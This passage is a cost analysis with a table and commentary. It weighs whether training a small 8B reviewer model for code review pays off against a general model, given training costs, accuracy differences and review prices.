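| Equal accuracy | $690 | none | – | 17,250 |
| Equal accuracy, plus $20,000 for staff and labels | $20,690 | none | – | 517,250 |
| Trained reviewer slightly worse | $690 | 1 in 1,000 reviews | $20 | 34,500 |
| Trained reviewer worse still | $690 | 1 in 500 reviews | $20 | never |
| Trained reviewer slightly better | $690 | 1 fewer in 1,000 reviews | $20 | 11,500 |

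At 100 reviews a day, the first case would take almost six months, and by then a better or cheaper general model may be available. Small differences in accuracy matter more than the price of the training run, because one extra missed bug in 500 reviews cancels the whole saving. Few teams could measure a difference that small.

The potential saving is much larger at Anthropic's prices. If a trained reviewer could do a $20 review for $10, the savings would cover the $20,690 after 2,069 reviews. But an 8B judge trained to compare short answers may not be able to do the work of several agents searching a codebase, and a model capable of that work would cost far more than $690 to train.
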